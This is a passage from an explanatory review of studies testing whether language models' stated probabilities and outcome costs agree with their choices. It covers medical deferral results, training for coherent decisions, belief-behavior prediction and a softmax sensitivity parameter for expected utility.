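| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 54.8% |

The high figures in the first column don't all come from careful weighing of risks. Some models deferred on almost every patient in some of the tasks, and a low enough penalty for deferring fits that behavior well.

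The last column is the most relevant to conditional scores. A model that reports how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would be is in effect filling in a decision table. But the best actions according to its table matched its choices only 24% to 58% of the time. Asking again how bad each outcome would be for a particular patient did not help much, with matches between 28% and 60%. A designer who checked such a table for consistency would have learned little about what the model would do.

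Including the model's own probability in the prompt made its choices more consistent with a single set of penalties for mistakes and deferrals, but it also changed which penalties fit. The models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen relative to the penalty for a mistake. A designer who adds a probability to make an agent more consistent may therefore also make it less cautious. Telling the models which penalties to use usually moved their choices in the right direction, but often by too little or too much.

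### When the prompt states the values

There is no need to infer values if the prompt states them. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) states them in the prompts for 200 cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a student has failed every course in the first year. The penalty is 100 for offering support that turns out to be unnecessary and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout. The model should therefore offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%.

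The model first estimated the probability of a dropout from the evidence alone. It then received the same evidence with the costs, and gave a probability and a decision in one response. This separates two mistakes. If the model's estimate rises from 5% to 20% once the cost of a dropout is included, the stakes have distorted its belief. If it gives 20% and still withholds support, its decision contradicts the belief in the same response. Comparing the belief and decision within one response avoids the main problem with the poker study, where they came from different prompts.

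The small models in this test, versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 with up to 12 billion parameters, made both mistakes. Training them to keep their original estimate and choose the action it implied made them substantially more consistent, and the improvement often carried over to new subjects and wordings. When the losses are known, a planner's designer can more simply ask the model only for the probability and have a program compare it with the threshold.

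Stronger models seem to need less help. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers it had not been fitted to.

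For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. These models also responded similarly to different wordings of the same rule, such as acting above a probability of 33%, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accepting a bet at 2-to-1 odds. Weaker models were harder to predict and more sensitive to wording.

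This is good evidence that strong models' stated beliefs and choices have a common source, at least for questions with two possible answers. It also suggests that the poker results would look better with a stronger model. But a model can rank cases sensibly and still use the wrong threshold. If a model is told to act when the probability is above 33% but acts only when it is above 50%, it will still act more often on the likelier cases.

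### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

An agent may follow expected value closely, loosely or not at all. Helzner describes a way to measure this with a single number, $\alpha$, in a formula for the probability of each choice:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha\,EU(a')}}$$

Here $EU(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ under the agent's own beliefs and values. When $\alpha$ is 0, the agent chooses at random. As $\alpha$ grows, it chooses the best action more often. In the scissors example, where the actions are worth 0.50 and 0.45, a robot with $\alpha$ = 20 would pick the better one 73% of the time, and a robot with $\alpha$ = 100 would do so more than 99% of the time.

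In simulations, Helzner could estimate $\alpha$ well from a realistic number of choices. The beliefs and values behind the choices were much harder to recover, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Helzner then applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two tasks: choosing which insurance claims to investigate and choosing between gambles. GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility in both tasks as the temperature rose, while the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were inconclusive. Helzner presents these results as illustrations and warns against reading $\alpha$ as a general score for rationality, since it depends on the task and the modeling assumptions.

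A high $\alpha$ would not show that an agent scores actions consistently across hypotheses. The method fits the agent's beliefs to its choices, so if the agent exaggerated the differences between actions' scores under one hypothesis, the fitted beliefs would give that hypothesis a higher probability. An agent that always followed its distorted scores could therefore appear highly sensitive to expected utility.

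### Finding the step that failed

A model can therefore give consistent scores and not act on them, as the mismatch between reported costs and diagnoses suggests. A bad choice also doesn't prove that the scores behind it were inconsistent. If a robot searches the study when the kitchen was the better choice, it may have had the wrong probability, stretched the scores in one column, or ignored a good table of scores.

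A researcher could distinguish these explanations by describing the situation to the robot's model in the same way each time and asking separately for its probabilities, its score for every action under every hypothesis, and its choice. If the expected value calculated from its answers is highest for the kitchen but the model chooses the study, it has not followed its scores. If the expected value is highest for the study, the researcher would have to compare the probabilities and scores with the true ones. Repeating each request would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

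None of these studies collected all three answers. The card players never rated their actions, and Okcu and colleagues inferred the grid agent's values from its moves. The medical models reported how bad mistakes would be, but only for types of mistake that a formula can describe. In a planner like PCE, a program always takes the highest-scoring leaf, so a bad choice must come from the tree, the ratings or the rule that combines them.
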